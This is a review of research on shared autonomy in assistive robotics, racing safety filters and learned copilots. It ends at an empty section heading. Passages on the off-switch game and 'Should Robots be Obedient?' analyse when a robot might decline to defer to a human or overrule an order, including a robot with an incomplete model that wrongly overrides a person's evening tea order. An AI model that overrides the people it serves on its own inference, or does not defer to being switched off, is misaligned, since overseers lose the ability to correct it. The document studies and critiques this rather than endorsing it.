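The 2015 study compared hindsight optimization with predict-then-blend on a simple grasping task. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt more in control with blending. One participant admitted to being faster with hindsight optimization but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants also leaned toward preferring blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), although with ten people this was not significantly different from neutral.

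The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the task and gave only small corrections. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because it was not approaching the object the way they wanted.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) added a harder task, in which people positioned a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick had two axes and the arm could move in six ways, so people had to press a button to switch between three control modes. The study included 23 able-bodied people, and the researchers analysed data from 22 of them. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: an unassisted joystick, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy.

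Before moving toward the food, people had to turn the fork to point downward, which was the most tedious part. Meanwhile, the blending system could not determine which bite they wanted. On average, it gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds, whereas people using hindsight optimization finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds. People also succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with blending or the unassisted joystick, and eight of them never switched modes while using it. Blending was not significantly better than the unassisted joystick in success, time or mode switches.

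This time, people ranked hindsight optimization above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control. Javdani and colleagues think the timing of the help mattered more than the amount, since blending helped after people had done the hard part themselves. However, people did not rank hindsight optimization significantly above the unassisted joystick.

Full autonomy was the fastest mode, but the program picked the bite itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. In the other modes, people named their bite aloud before each attempt so that the researchers could judge success. A robot that understood speech could have identified the goal from the start, but the study did not test the obvious alternative of asking the person and then doing the whole task. Javdani and colleagues argue that people cannot always specify a goal precisely,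 for example when choosing where to put an object down, and that earlier research found that explicit instructions hinder collaboration.

In a third study, the person and the robot worked side by side instead of controlling the same arm. HERB stamped four gift boxes while the person tied ribbons around them, and it had to avoid the box the person was working on. Among the 21 of 28 participants included in the analysis of hand distances, the robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the person's with hindsight optimization. With a system that predicted one box and committed to it, their hands were that close 0.44% of the time. But the task took longer with hindsight optimization, 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6, because constant replanning slowed the robot. People's ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision, not on the method.

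### Where the assumptions fail

A robot that expects to learn the goal at the next step has no reason to act to find it out. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because people give commands all the time anyway. They also expect that a robot that kept steering people into informative positions would be frustrating. But some commands reveal very little. If one cup is on a shelf directly above another, commands from a joystick in horizontal mode cannot show which cup the person wants. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) let the robot select the control mode in which the person's next movement would reveal the most. In a pilot study, eight people could request this help, and they made most of their requests early in the task.

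In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for situations in which hindsight optimization fails. Their program varied the positions of bottles on a table and the path of a simulated user, trying 10,000 combinations in each run. As expected, the robot often went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the user's commands were erratic. It also failed with an almost perfect user when one bottle stood directly behind the other. On its way to the far bottle, the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there, although the user kept pushing toward the far one.

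They traced this to two details. First, the cost function assigned a lower cost to each moment the arm spent close to an object, to help with the final alignment, so staying near the front bottle looked like evidence that the user wanted it. Second, the simulated user pushed more gently when close to the next point on the path, so the robot's confident pull toward the front bottle cancelled the command. A real user could free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would be fighting the assistance. Removing the reduced cost near objects solved the problem in the cases they examined. They also suggest allowing for the user to change goals, which would stop the robot from becoming too certain. In the same simulations, linear blending hit obstacles when the user and robot chose opposite sides, as Trautman had predicted, while hindsight optimization avoided them.

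The robot is also limited to helping with goals on its list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to keep the list up to date. Once the person has picked up a sponge, for example, the model may propose "clean the plate" as a goal. The system uses Bayes' rule to weigh the proposals against the person's commands, and the language model writes short programs for carrying them out. If the commands match none of the goals, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing methods, though they had to correct small errors in the programs. The system also goes back to blending toward the single most likely goal, so it does not choose movements that suit several goals at once.

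Errors in the user model are harder to notice. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) points out that a person may give a command they didn't intend, for physical or cognitive reasons. A robot that treats a slip of the hand as deliberate learns the wrong thing. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, replace the fixed model with one that accounts for the operator's past commands and how far they departed from an ideal operator's. They applied it to a timber-harvesting machine, with operators who varied in skill and willingness to cooperate. Farhadi and colleagues describe a simpler strategy, in which the robot helps more when a person is slow or erratic and less when the person is doing well.

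Finally, the method assumes that people ignore the assistance when they choose their commands, but in the grasping study some people stopped steering in directions that the robot already handled. If the robot treats the lack of a command as evidence about the goal, it may infer the wrong one. People also cannot see what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes movements that make the inferred goal obvious, so that the person can tell whether to stop steering or correct the robot. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) displays the likely goals in the person's view and uses a wristband to signal when the robot needs more input. This relaxes the assumptions that the robot cannot ask for information and that the person does not respond to what it has inferred.

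### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second decision-maker, whereas hindsight optimization treats the person as a source of evidence. In the paper's model, which researchers now often call an *assistance game*, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot may be uncertain about a goal, as in the cup example, or about a whole set of preferences. The best joint strategy is still the solution of a POMDP, and the robot needs to remember only the current state and the probabilities it assigns to the human's possible preferences.

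The human now has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes many more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the human prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the pair is worth 1, which is 0.04 less. But a robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

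Such games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs exponentially less computation and does not assume the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the human still acted in ways that taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward when it interpreted those actions as teaching.

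*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human stop it. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to the human is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, because the bad action never happens. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should defer as long as e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 5%. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who makes mistakes. The paper gives the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch.

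### When to depart from an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in every round and can follow it or do something else. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better whenever the person sometimes errs. This is because the robot can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects a better result.

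For example, a person might always prefer coffee to tea but order the wrong drink a fifth of the time. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that infers the person's preference begins with equal odds, and each order changes them by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After four orders for coffee and one for tea, the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1, in favour of coffee, so the robot brings coffee in response to the tea order. In the long run it is almost always right, a gain of nearly 20 percentage points over the obedient robot. If the person made mistakes 40% of the time, the possible gain would be 40 points, but each order would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so the robot would learn more slowly. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

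Now suppose the person never makes mistakes but likes tea in the evening, when they place a fifth of their orders. The robot's model does not include the time of day. The robot receives the same four coffee orders for every tea order, draws the same conclusion and brings coffee every evening. It is wrong a fifth of the time, whereas an obedient robot would always be right. This robot cannot tell from the orders alone whether the person makes mistakes or has a preference that its model leaves out.

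In the simulations, the person chose among ten actions in each round, and ten features of the actions determined their value. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

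They also recommend that the robot estimate preferences by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. This robot follows the first order it receives as long as some preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. It also acts the same way if it misjudges how often the person errs, because the misjudgement scales all the estimated preferences by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The theoretically best robot, which starts with prior expectations about the person, has neither property.

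The rule about first orders can be used to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten rounds in the simulations, and checks whether it would have followed each order if it had seen no others. If it often would not have, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and equally well when the model was complete.

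However, the check would not catch the preference for evening tea. Any single tea order makes sense if the person likes tea, so the robot would pass the check and then start to overrule the person. The check works better when there are many options and an incomplete model cannot explain some of the choices. The theory also assumes that mistakes are random, so the robot would infer that someone who orders a third coffee every day and always regrets it wants three coffees.

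Milli and colleagues tested no real people, but the same problem occurred in the feeding study. The camera sometimes slightly misjudged the food's position, and people tried to move the fork to the right spot. The robot had no goal there, so it kept pushing the fork back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest having the robot reduce its help when a person repeatedly resists it, which would have avoided this. Fu and colleagues apply the same caution during the task by returning control to the person when commands fit no known goal.

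A robot may also have to refuse a dangerous order, whatever the person prefers. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for such refusals. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can obey, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for appropriateness, safety and trust, among other things, and say who would be to blame if something went wrong.

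## Racing assistance that limits errors or teaches skill

A robot can refuse a dangerous order without knowing what the person wants, as long as it can recognise the danger. In a racing car, a safety filter checks the driver's steering, throttle and braking many times a second. It steps in only when a crash would otherwise become unavoidable, and changes the driver's inputs as little as possible.

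Simulated racing is a hard test for such a filter because fast drivers deliberately stay close to the limit. The filter must act early enough to prevent a crash but not so early that it slows them down. It may also stop drivers from learning, since they no longer see the results of their mistakes. Another system for simulated racing therefore steers learners toward the situations in which practice should help them most.

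### States from which the car can still be saved

Suppose a car is heading for a barrier at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by 9 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 900/18 = 50 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the barrier, the driver can still do anything for a moment. At 45 metres, the car will hit the barrier whatever the driver does.

The *maximal safe set* contains every state from which some series of commands avoids a crash indefinitely. In the example, these are the states in which the distance d is at least v²/18. *Reachability analysis* is the branch of control theory that calculates such sets. The maximal safe set resembles the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture, but it allows for the best possible manoeuvre, not just the one a particular backup controller would make.

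The calculation gives each state x a safety value V(x), which is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it is driven as well as possible from now on. In the example, V = d − v²/18. This is 10 metres when the barrier is 60 metres away and −5 metres when it is 45 metres away. In general,

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

where g(x) is the present distance to the danger and u is the command. A state is therefore only as safe as the best state that can follow it.

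A simple filter could wait until V is almost zero and then brake as hard as possible, much as Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to pull up. A *control barrier function* allows a smoother correction. Its value is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, and the filter limits how fast that value may fall. The limit shrinks toward zero as the car nears the edge, so the car can approach the edge but never cross it.

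V can serve as this number, which leads to the following rule:

choose the u that minimises ‖u_human − u‖²

subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x)

Here Q(x, u) is the smallest future margin if the car executes u now and is driven perfectly afterwards. Unlike an ordinary action value, it does not add up rewards. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.7, a single step may use up at most 30% of the remaining margin.

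In the table, the driver starts 60 metres from the barrier and never brakes. Both filters check the car ten times a second.

| Time | Margin V and braking, γ = 0.7 | Margin V and braking, last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10 m, none | 10 m, none |
| 0.1 s | 7 m, 2.7 m/s² | 7 m, none |
| 0.2 s | 4.9 m, 4.5 m/s² | 4 m, none |
| 0.3 s | 3.4 m, 5.8 m/s² | 1 m, 9 m/s² |
| 0.4 s | 2.4 m, 6.7 m/s² | 1 m, 9 m/s² |

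Both cars stop before the barrier. The smooth filter starts braking 0.2 seconds earlier and increases the braking gradually, while the last-moment filter goes straight to full braking. Inside the safe set, the smooth filter always permits at least one command, because perfect braking keeps V from falling.

### Parallel autonomy and minimal intervention

Earlier systems followed the same principle but predicted danger only over a fixed period. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that plans about nine seconds ahead and controls steering and speed together. It looks for a plan that stays close to the driver's steering angle and acceleration, keeps the car on the road, and holds the probability of hitting another vehicle below a set limit. The program represents every other vehicle as an ellipse that gets larger later in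 the plan, because the vehicle's position becomes less certain.

The program does not predict what the driver will do next, so it gives nearly all the weight to the driver's command at the start of the plan and only a tenth after half a second. Beyond that, it mostly plans a smooth drive along the lane. It also nudges a driver who strays from the middle of the lane, so its intervention is not purely minimal. But it did not force a driver who had stopped at a junction to set off again.

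Schwarting and colleagues tested the program in a simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. They gave it deliberately unsafe commands in 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, and there were no collisions. The true collision rate in such turns could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. On a race track, a driver entered a sharp bend too fast to stay on the road unaided. The program slowed the car, took a path similar to a racing line, and accelerated out of the bend. It used a simplified car model that leaves out tyre sliding, and limited how fast the car could turn so that the model stayed accurate. This limit would restrict a racing driver who wants to use all of the available grip.

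*Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a program that does not rely on a lane or route, because a person may have no fixed goal. At every step, the program predicts where about 10,000 possible commands would lead, using a model of the machine learned from data. It discards the commands predicted to lead to danger and executes the remaining one closest to the user's. A graphics processor makes this fast enough to repeat 60 to 100 times a second.

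Twenty people used the program with a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot and a simulated race car. They could control each however they liked, as long as the robot did not fall over and the car stayed on the road. With assistance, they avoided failure significantly more often in both tasks and kept going significantly longer. They said they preferred having the assistance and did not find it frustrating.

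The benefit was larger for the balancing robot than for the car. For the robot, an average of 50% of the commands the program tried were safe with assistance, compared with 28% without. For the car, 35% were safe with assistance and 38% without, which Broad and colleagues suggest is because most people already knew how to handle a car. They also saw participants test the assistance by driving at the edge of safety and even trying to make it fail, though the same people were much more careful without it. Researchers who study cars and fighter aircraft worry about this kind of behavioural adaptation, which appeared here within a single session.

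The method predicts each command's effect by assuming that the user will keep giving nearly the same command. It can therefore reject a command that would be safe if the user corrected it a moment later. It can also accept an unsafe command if it doesn't predict far enough ahead. For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 50 metres to stop and a barrier is 45 metres away. A program that looks one second ahead would detect no danger, because the car travels only 30 metres in that time. Broad and colleagues added a hand-tuned safety margin around obstacles to allow for errors in the model. A safety value covers the whole future, so it doesn't need a fixed horizon.

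### The filter in Assetto Corsa

For a real racing car, or a realistic simulation of one, the safety value is too complicated to calculate exactly. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to estimate it in the racing game Assetto Corsa. The team, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, had no access to the equations the game uses to move the car. The network learned by reinforcement learning from 133 numbers that describe the car, the track ahead and the nearest opponent. A second network learned a fallback policy, which tries to keep the car as safe as possible.

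The margin g was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever was smaller. Training took more than three weeks, partly because the game runs only in real time. After each failure, the game puts the car back on the track at a standstill, where there is little to learn about danger. Another program therefore brought the car up to speed, and often into dangerous situations, before each period of training.

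While someone is driving, the filter runs 30 times a second. It tests 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback command, and executes the one closest to the driver's that satisfies the rule with γ = 0.7. This amounts to blending with the smallest α that is safe by the network's estimate. Because the filter searches only this line, it may miss a safe command closer to the driver's. For example, if the fallback policy would both brake and steer, the filter changes both the braking and the steering, even when braking alone would be enough. When Oh and colleagues searched all possible commands instead, errors in the network made the results less safe.

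In the study, 83 participants drove on a simulated Silverstone circuit. Twenty-nine drove with the smooth filter, 29 with a last-moment filter that used the same networks, and 25 without a filter. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes, in their assigned condition for ten, and unassisted again for five. Before the middle session, all participants heard that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect the groups equally. Arrows on the screen showed any changes to the driver's steering, throttle or braking. A slower opponent gave drivers a reason to overtake.

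Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures in total, but not significantly fewer collisions. Oh and colleagues point out that drivers often overtook too fast in unsuitable places and left the track instead of hitting the opponent, which may have hidden a difference in collisions.

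The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, but they felt different to the drivers.

| | Smooth filter | Last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the session with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's command | 0.184 | 0.305 |
| Felt control | Significantly higher than with the last-moment filter | Fell compared with the first session |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher than in both other groups | Lower than with the smooth filter |

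Drivers felt more in control with the smooth filter, even though it acted more often. The size of corrections therefore seems to affect the sense of control more than how often they occur.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smooth filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving unassisted, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating, though the difference from the smooth-filter group was not statistically significant. With groups of 29 and 25 drivers, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss in sense of control.

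The filter did not make drivers significantly faster either, although the smooth-filter group was the only one to average under three minutes on the final lap of the middle session. When the filters were switched off for the last session, lap times rose in both groups that had used one, while the drivers who had never had a filter continued to improve and ended up slightly faster. None of these differences was significant, but the pattern is consistent with over-reliance on the filters.

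### What the guarantee depends on

Like the Simplex guarantee, the filter's guarantee holds only if several things are true of the actual car and track.

The first requirement is an accurate model of the car. Suppose rain cuts the braking in the earlier example from 9 to 6 m/s², so the car needs 75 metres to stop. A last-moment filter still set for 9 m/s² will start to brake 50 metres from the barrier, and the car will hit it at √(900 − 2 × 6 × 50), or about 17 m/s. The Assetto Corsa filter was trained and tested with one car on one track, in ideal weather and without tyre wear.

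Small measurement errors can also cause a crash. If the barrier is 5 metres closer than the sensors indicate, the same filter starts braking 45 metres away, and the car hits the barrier at 9.5 m/s even on dry tyres. Schwarting and colleagues assumed that the program had the positions of the car, the road edges and the other vehicles. In a game, the program can read these positions directly.

Other drivers create a conflict between safety and racing. A filter that guaranteed safety against anything an opponent might do would have to keep the cars far apart, because an opponent alongside can always swerve into the driver. Oh and colleagues therefore trained the filter against the game's ordinary opponents rather than ones that try to cause a crash. They state that this rules out an absolute guarantee against collisions. Schwarting and colleagues instead accept a small, fixed probability of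 collision, but that figure is only as accurate as the predictions of how other vehicles will move.

The mathematical proof applies to the exact safety value, but the filter uses a network's estimate of it. If the network overestimates this value, the filter can approve a command from which the car cannot recover. Engineers can check a learned value with statistical tests or separate verification methods, but Oh and colleagues left this to other work. Their evidence that the filter is safe comes from 29 ten-minute sessions, or just under five hours of assisted driving.

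### Whether assistance erodes skill

The slower laps after the filter was switched off may mean that drivers lost a skill they had, or that they failed to gain one because the filter took away their practice. Either could happen with any form of assistance, but a short experiment can detect the second effect far more easily than the first.

The correlational evidence available to de Winter and colleagues in 2022 included a simulator study in which short-haul airline pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may have had less manual practice to begin with. A proper experiment would need one group to use automation for a long time and another to avoid it, which few people would agree to do.

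Experiments on skills that people stop practising are much older. In a 1958 study, participants learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead, then returned one or two years later. They were worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. Other research found that people retain continuous control skills like this one better than the steps of a procedure. These findings are reassuring for drivers who can practise again before a race, but much less reassuring for drivers who must take over from automation within seconds.

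Later medical studies give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Their clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

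Critics have questioned whether this was a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse at the task.

A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

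| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they used it, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The adjusted fall in the Polish study was 31%, so a loss that large is unlikely given the Norwegian results, although the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues had no group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

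Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that assistance can displace practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI chatbot while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the chatbot.

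That gap was probably too large because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot, who could get the answers from it. In a second experiment, which excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained significant among 585 people.

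How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without it. People chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain the result. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked an AI for help more often when each request cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and those who worked more on their own improved more.

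*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments on AI assistance and concludes that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill. In one, unrestricted AI help with school mathematics lowered students' later results without it, but a tutor designed to support learning largely prevented this. Another found no later loss. These experiments involved fractions, puzzles and programming, and steering a car may be different, but they suggest that the design of the assistance affects how much people learn.

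### Steering learners toward useful practice

*Proximal State Nudging* applies this idea to driving. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, a paper from Stanford, the University of California, Los Angeles and the Toyota Research Institute, take their starting point from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He called the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help the "zone of proximal development". The method looks for states in which this gap is large. It estimates the *learnability* of a state s as

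φ(s) = expected reward with assistance − expected reward without assistance

with both attempts starting from s, and then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. On a straight stretch of road, a beginner might score 95 alone and 97 with help, a gap of 2. In a difficult bend, the scores might be 40 and 90, a gap of 50. If the car is already spinning off the track, they might be 5 and 8, because help comes too late.

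The program then compares several possible paths τ and chooses the one with the highest score:

J(τ) = w₁ × (average learnability along τ) + w₂ × (task reward of τ)

Srivastava and colleagues weight learnability and reward equally, at 0.5 each. If one path has an average learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, and another has 0.7 and 0.6, their scores are 0.55 and 0.65. The program therefore guides the learner along the second path, although the first would give a better immediate result. The method also gives less help where there is more to learn, by multiplying the blending weight α by 1 − φ. If α is normally 0.8 and φ is 0.7, α falls to 0.24, and the learner can see more clearly what their own commands do.

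The measure can overrate states that are too hard for the learner. Learnability is supposed to be low in these states, but the formula ensures this only if the assisted attempt also fails. When an expert controller supplies most of the command, it may succeed in situations far beyond a beginner's ability, and the formula would then give a high score to a state where the beginner might learn little.

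The researchers first tried the method on simulated students in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. After 300 attempts, students trained with it landed more successfully on their own than students trained with blending, with a learned copilot or without help. They also did better than those trained with an earlier method that overrides a student's serious mistakes but deliberately lets some through. The simulated students learned by a standard algorithm, and people may learn differently.

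### Results with human drivers

Two experiments followed, each with 30 people in a driving simulator. In each experiment, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blending at α = 0.8 and ten without assistance. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice so that the researchers could measure each person's improvement.

In the racing experiment, participants drove two laps of a simulated two-mile track before practice, two during and two after. The program had estimated learnability from 50 earlier drives by beginners, with and without help. The estimates were highest near a tight turn toward the end of the lap and depended on speed. The program would nudge a slow driver to take the turn wide and guide a fast one toward the stretch after the middle of the turn.

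In the parking experiment, participants practised parallel parking four times in a 13-metre gap between two cars. They then parked twice from a starting angle they had practised and twice from a new one.

| Result | Proximal State Nudging compared with blending | Compared with unaided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About five times larger | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: improvement in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger, but not significantly | Significantly larger |
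| Racing: collisions during practice | Similar, both low | Less than half as many |
| Parking: improvement from the familiar angle | Larger, with weak statistical support | Larger, with weak statistical support |
| Parking: improvement from the new angle | Up to seven times larger | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Significantly fewer |

The method therefore combined much of the safety of blending with more learning, but unaided practice improved lap times the most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that unaided drivers concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving, such as smooth control. But participants had been told to finish each lap as quickly as possible, so unaided practice worked best for the goal they were given. It also led to more than twice as many collisions, which matter far more in a real car than in a simulator.

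The method's advantage in similarity to an expert also partly results from its design, because the program guided people along expert drivers' paths. In parking, blending was even safer during practice. The sevenfold gain came mainly from the unfamiliar angle, though a ratio like this can be large simply because the blending group hardly improved. The gain at that angle may indicate that people had learned a strategy and not just a sequence of movements. Some described a better understanding of when to turn the wheel, while those who had practised alone mostly mentioned getting used to its sensitivity.

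With ten people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Blending at α = 0.8 is a weak baseline for teaching, since it leaves the learner only a fifth of the control. The experiments did not include blending with a lower weight, or with a weight that falls as the learner improves. Proximal State Nudging changes both the path and the amount of help, so a simpler system that only reduced its help at the right moments might have taught people just as well.

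Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce "skill atrophy", but their experiments compared how much people gained from a few practice runs and did not test whether skilled drivers lose ability after months of assistance. The final tests took place in the same one-hour session as the practice, so the improvement may not have lasted until the next day.

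## Learned copilots in the Lunar Lander game and on robots

The simulated students in the Proximal State Nudging experiments practised on the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. Several research groups have used the same game to study learned copilots, which learn to help by trial and error or from recordings of experts. Hindsight optimization needs a model of the machine, a list of possible goals and a model of how the person chooses commands. Most learned copilots do without some or all of these, but many need a partner to practise with, usually a simulated person because people cannot play for weeks on end.

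### A landing site only the person can see

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tested their copilot on a free version of Lunar Lander, which Atari first developed in 1979. The player fires a main engine to slow the craft's fall and side thrusters to steer it. The game updates 50 times a second, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 updates (20 seconds). Two flags mark the landing site, which changes between attempts. The copilot receives the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and a signal when a leg touches the ground, but not the position of the flags.

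This makes the game a useful test of shared control. People can see where to land, but most crash because they cannot keep the craft stable. A program can learn to stabilize it but can infer the landing site only from the person's commands. The landing site stands for any goal that a person might have and a machine cannot observe. The game also takes little computing power to run, so a copilot can crash thousands of times while it learns. Researchers in this area call the person the *pilot*.

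### Carrying out the closest acceptable action

Reddy and colleagues' copilot is a neural network that estimates the action value Q of every possible action. Its input combines the state of the craft with the person's current command, which the network treats like one more sensor reading. In training, leftward commands came more often when the landing site was on the left, so moving left after one tended to earn more reward. The network therefore learns to give leftward actions higher values after a leftward command, without ever estimating where the site is.

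The reward has two parts. The first penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the person wants to land. The second is a large bonus for landing at the site, or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. The copilot needs the second part only once per attempt, so the person could supply it by pressing a button.

A copilot that always took the action with the highest value might ignore the person for long stretches. People steer by watching what their commands do, so their commands would then get worse. Reddy and colleagues instead discard the actions that are much worse than the best one and carry out whichever of the rest is closest to the person's command. An action a is acceptable if

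Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (Q(best) − Q(worst))

A tolerance of 0 gives the copilot full control because only the best action is acceptable, while a tolerance of 1 makes every action acceptable and so gives the person full control. Raising the tolerance therefore has the opposite effect to raising the blending weight, although the paper also calls the tolerance α.

Each action combines a steering choice (left, right or off) with a main engine choice (on or off). The copilot measures how close an action is to the person's by counting how many of the two choices match. The following example shows four of the six actions when the craft is falling fast and the person commands left with the engine off.

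| Action | Action value Q | Points above the worst | Choices that match the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine off | −60 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, engine off | −30 | 30 | 1 |
| Left, engine on | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | 40 | 100 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.6, an action must be at least 0.4 × 100 = 40 points above the worst. Only the two actions with the engine on qualify, and the copilot carries out "left, engine on" because that action keeps the person's steering. With a tolerance of 0.1, the minimum rises to 90 points and the copilot steers right.

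The rule has to subtract the worst value because action values can be negative. Without the subtraction, if the best value were −10, the threshold would be 0.4 × (−10) = −4, and even the best action would fall below it. But the subtraction also means that the rule compares actions only with one another. If the four values were 50, 50.3, 50.8 and 51, the copilot would make the same choices, although it would hardly matter what the craft did. At any tolerance below 1, the copilot overrules a person who picks the worst action even when that action is harmless, which the racing filter would not do.

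### Simulated pilots, players and a quadrotor

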